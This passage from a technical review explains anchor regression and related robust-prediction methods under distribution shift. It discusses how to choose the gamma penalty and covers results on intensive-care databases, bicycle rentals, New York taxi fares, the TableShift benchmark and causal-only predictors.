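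Londschien and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps most at the most dissimilar hospitals. This holds for the percentage gains, but less clearly for the gains measured in patients. The number of patients doubled for MIMIC-III and eICU, which belong to the core group, while the gain for the children's database was modest.

### When outside data stop helping

The same approach shows when a hospital should use outside data at all. The study identifies three regimes:

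- With very few local patients, it is best to use the model trained elsewhere unchanged.
- With more, it is best to refit that model on the local patients.
- With many, it is best to ignore the outside data and train on local patients alone.

To refit a linear model, the researchers minimised the error on local patients plus a penalty α‖b − b_source‖², where b_source contains the coefficients learned elsewhere. With one input scaled to a mean square of 1, the fitted coefficient is a weighted average of the local and outside estimates, with weights n/(n + α) and α/(n + α). If α is 100, the outside estimate gets 80% of the weight with 25 local observations and 10% with 900. For boosted trees, the researchers kept the splits and moved each leaf's value part of the way towards the one that best fitted the local patients.

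For boosted models on the core databases other than SICdb, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. The outside data stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. The Amsterdam database gained about 1,400 patients a year, so a similar hospital would need at least seven years to reach that range.

The outside data helped far less when the hospital was very different. For lactate and creatinine in children, they helped only as much as data from about 100 of the hospital's own patients. A children's hospital would therefore gain more from labelling a few hundred of its own cases than from any choice of gamma.

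More outside data can also help. In earlier work, Burger and colleagues (2025) trained a large model on intensive-care data and found that it performed about as well at new hospitals as a model trained on several thousand local patients. They estimated that quadrupling the outside data improves predictions about as much as doubling the local data.

### Choosing the anchor

Londschien and colleagues compared four anchors for predicting lactate:

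- the database label
- the database label combined with the year, hospital ward, insurance and type of admission
- the patient's diagnosis codes
- an identifier for each patient

Diagnosis codes violate the requirement that the anchor be exogenous. Hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay, so they depend on what happened to the patient. Yet with each of the four anchors, some gamma above 1 improved linear predictions on SICdb, NWICU and the children's database. The results for boosting were similar but noisier.

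This result is encouraging for analysts who have no clean anchor, but the worst-case theorem does not cover an anchor that depends on the outcome. The penalty might help simply because it makes the average error more equal across patient types. A different mix of diagnoses or different hospital coding practices could change the result.

Using each patient as an environment also limits the effective gamma to roughly eight, however large the nominal gamma is. This follows from the formula for small environments given earlier, because the core databases contain about eight lactate observations per patient on average.

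### Choosing gamma

The researchers chose gamma by leave-one-environment-out validation, one of the selection rules in DomainBed, picking the value with the lowest average error on the held-out databases. For classification, they measured error with the negative log-likelihood because it also penalises badly calibrated probabilities.

This procedure usually selected a gamma between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too low for the three set apart. A hospital with shifts five times as large as those typical in training would require gamma = 25, but validation on six fairly similar databases gives no reason to choose such a large value.

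Picking the gamma with the lowest maximum error over the held-out databases is an unreliable alternative when their noise levels differ, even though anchor regression is meant to limit the worst error. The following invented example shows why. Each error is the sum of the squared mean residual, which is due to shift, and a part due to noise.

| Held-out hospital | Shift, γ = 1 | Noise, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 1 | Shift, γ = 10 | Noise, γ = 10 | Total, γ = 10 |
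|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Hospital A has the highest error at both values of gamma, so worst-case validation depends only on its error and selects gamma = 1. The large improvement at hospital C has no effect on the choice. Average error falls from 3.1 to 2.7, so validation by the average would select gamma = 10. In the real data, errors differed between databases by much more than the anchor penalty changed them, so the same problem is likely to arise.

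One could also choose gamma using prior knowledge about the size of future shifts, since gamma has a precise meaning in the linear theorem. But the best gamma also depended on ordinary regularisation, the penalty on the size of the coefficients. When Londschien and colleagues made that penalty ten times stronger, the best gamma fell by a factor of about ten. They saw this for both creatinine and lactate, and know of no earlier work that explains it.

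When gamma changes tenfold, the size of the shifts covered changes by a factor of 3.2, yet the shifts at the new hospital were the same throughout. An analyst who sets gamma from the expected shift alone could therefore set it far too high or too low. Tuning both penalties together is safer.

Boosted trees showed no clear interaction of this kind. At a given tree depth, the effect of gamma looked similar with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 trees. This suggests that the anchor penalty acts mainly in the early iterations.

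A small sample from the new hospital makes gamma much easier to choose. When refitting, the researchers chose it by cross-validation on the local patients, so they did not have to guess how much the hospital differed from the training data.

### Bicycle rentals

With hundreds of environments, validation can use a high quantile of the error, so that no single environment determines the result. Rothenhäusler and colleagues did this in the original anchor regression paper, using 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and used the day as the anchor.

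They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They calculated the mean squared error for each test day and compared quantiles of these daily errors. A gamma of about 2 gave the lowest 90% quantile, about 10% below that of OLS. Larger gammas further lowered errors on the worst days but slightly raised them on the best days.

This agrees with the theory in direction and partly in size. For Gaussian data, the formula given earlier sets gamma to 2.71 for the 90% quantile, fairly close to the observed 2, but to 0.004 for the 5% quantile, where the best value in the data was about 0.35. The results support the advice to choose gamma by validation instead of by the formula.

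The 10% gain is again somewhat optimistic because Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the best gamma on the test blocks themselves. To choose gamma in advance, they recommend fixing the quantile first, holding out whole days, and picking the gamma that minimises that quantile on the held-out days. This assumes that future days will vary roughly as past ones did.

Their other application measures whether findings replicate rather than prediction error. They ranked associations between genes in one human tissue and checked whether the strongest were also among the strongest in 12 other tissues. Ranking by how strong a coefficient remained as gamma varied between 0 and 1 gave more matches than ranking by an ordinary lasso.

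The lasso explained 37% of the variance on average in new samples from the tissue it was trained on. In samples from a different tissue, the average was slightly below zero, which is worse than predicting the mean.

### Taxi fares before and during the pandemic

Londschien used New York taxi data to test CVaR anchor regression, which applies the anchor penalty to the environments with the largest mean errors. The training data were about 6 million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments. The test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

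The models predicted the logarithm of the total fare from distance, duration, time of day, payment type and similar inputs. On this scale, a mean residual of 0.1 in a zone means that fares there were about 10% higher than predicted. Londschien fitted a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network with three hidden layers, and measured the average error over all zones and over the worst 10% of zones, weighting zones by their number of trips.

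For all three kinds of model, lowering gamma together with α (the fraction of the data on which the penalty concentrates) reduced the error in the worst zones and left the average error about the same. When Londschien compared fits with similar average errors, the error was lower in about the worst fifth of zones.

The result matters because the linear guarantee does not cover the trees or the network. However, the pickup zones were already the training environments, so this is more a test of a new period than of new places. The comparison also matches models by their average error in April 2020, which an analyst in July 2019 could not have known.

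### TableShift

Results on TableShift, a benchmark for tabular data, are less favourable to robust training. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The methods included group DRO, IRM, V-REx and CORAL, but not anchor regression. The table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned boosted-tree model lost in the new environment on eight of the tasks.

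| Prediction | What separates old and new environments | Loss of accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer by a pupil is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Low rate of degree completion | Type of college | 11.2 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Readmission of a diabetic patient | Source of admission | 5.9 |
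| Diagnosis of diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

No method consistently beat the baselines, boosted trees and a simple neural network. Across tasks and methods, accuracy in the training environments had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy in the new ones. The same pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", also appears in image benchmarks.

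Some robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new environments by losing accuracy in the old ones. A narrower gap is not an advantage in itself. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 80% is still better in the new environment than one that falls from 79% to 78%.

The size of the gap was closely related to changes in how often the outcome occurred. These changes and accuracy in the training environments together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy in new environments. Methods designed for such label shifts did not reduce the effect.

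A change in the outcome's frequency can lower a model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy within each outcome class stays the same. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of patients who have a disease and 95% of those who don't. If 10% of patients have the disease, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If 30% have it, accuracy falls to 84.5%. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a harder mix of cases, much as a higher noise level raises error in regression.

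Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where the baseline's accuracy changed significantly, so TableShift, like WILDS, does not measure how often accuracy drops in new environments. Only 10 of its 15 tasks have several training environments, which IRM and V-REx require. The robust methods used simple neural networks, so comparing them with boosted trees is partly a comparison of model types.

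None of these studies compares anchor regression with group DRO on many real held-out environments. Of the two, TableShift includes only group DRO, while the intensive-care, bicycle and taxi tests include only anchor regression. It is therefore still unknown whether the theoretical differences between the methods matter on real tabular data.

### Predictors that use only causes

The invariance methods rest on the idea that causes of the outcome predict it more reliably in new environments than other inputs do. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this idea on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the inputs that causally influence the outcome and compared models trained on these alone with models trained on all the inputs.

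The models with all the inputs were more accurate than the causal models in every task, in both the training environments and the new ones. The drop in accuracy from old to new environments was also no smaller for the causal models. Recent causal methods for domain generalisation did no better than ordinary training on the causal inputs. Algorithms that search for causes either failed to run or chose inputs that worked no better than the researchers' selection. The findings held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in classifying the inputs.

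A small model shows how the first result can arise. Suppose C causes Y, and Y causes E:

Y = C + εY
E = Y + εE

where C and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The best prediction from C alone has a risk of 1. The best prediction from both inputs, which is the average of C and E, has a risk of 0.5. If a new environment raises E by s, the second risk becomes 0.5 + s²/4, which stays below 1 until s exceeds 1.41. That is about 0.8 standard deviations of E. Dropping E therefore pays off only if its relation to the outcome changes a good deal.

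This example does not explain the second result, because in it the causal predictor has the same risk however far E shifts. In the 16 real tasks, the causal models lost as much accuracy as the others. This suggests either that the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome also changed, perhaps because important causes were missing from the data, or that the new environments contained more hard-to-predict cases.

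The study's results are consistent with the theorem that causal coefficients are the minimax solution when shifts of the inputs can be arbitrarily large, because the shifts in these datasets were not of the kind or size that the theorem addresses. Based on their results, Nastl and Hardt advise practitioners to train the best possible model on all available inputs. That advice is sound for environments that differ about as much as those in the study, but a model trained this way has no protection against a much larger shift in an input that is not a cause.

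*When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes the problem to confounding, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) examines the case of limited data.
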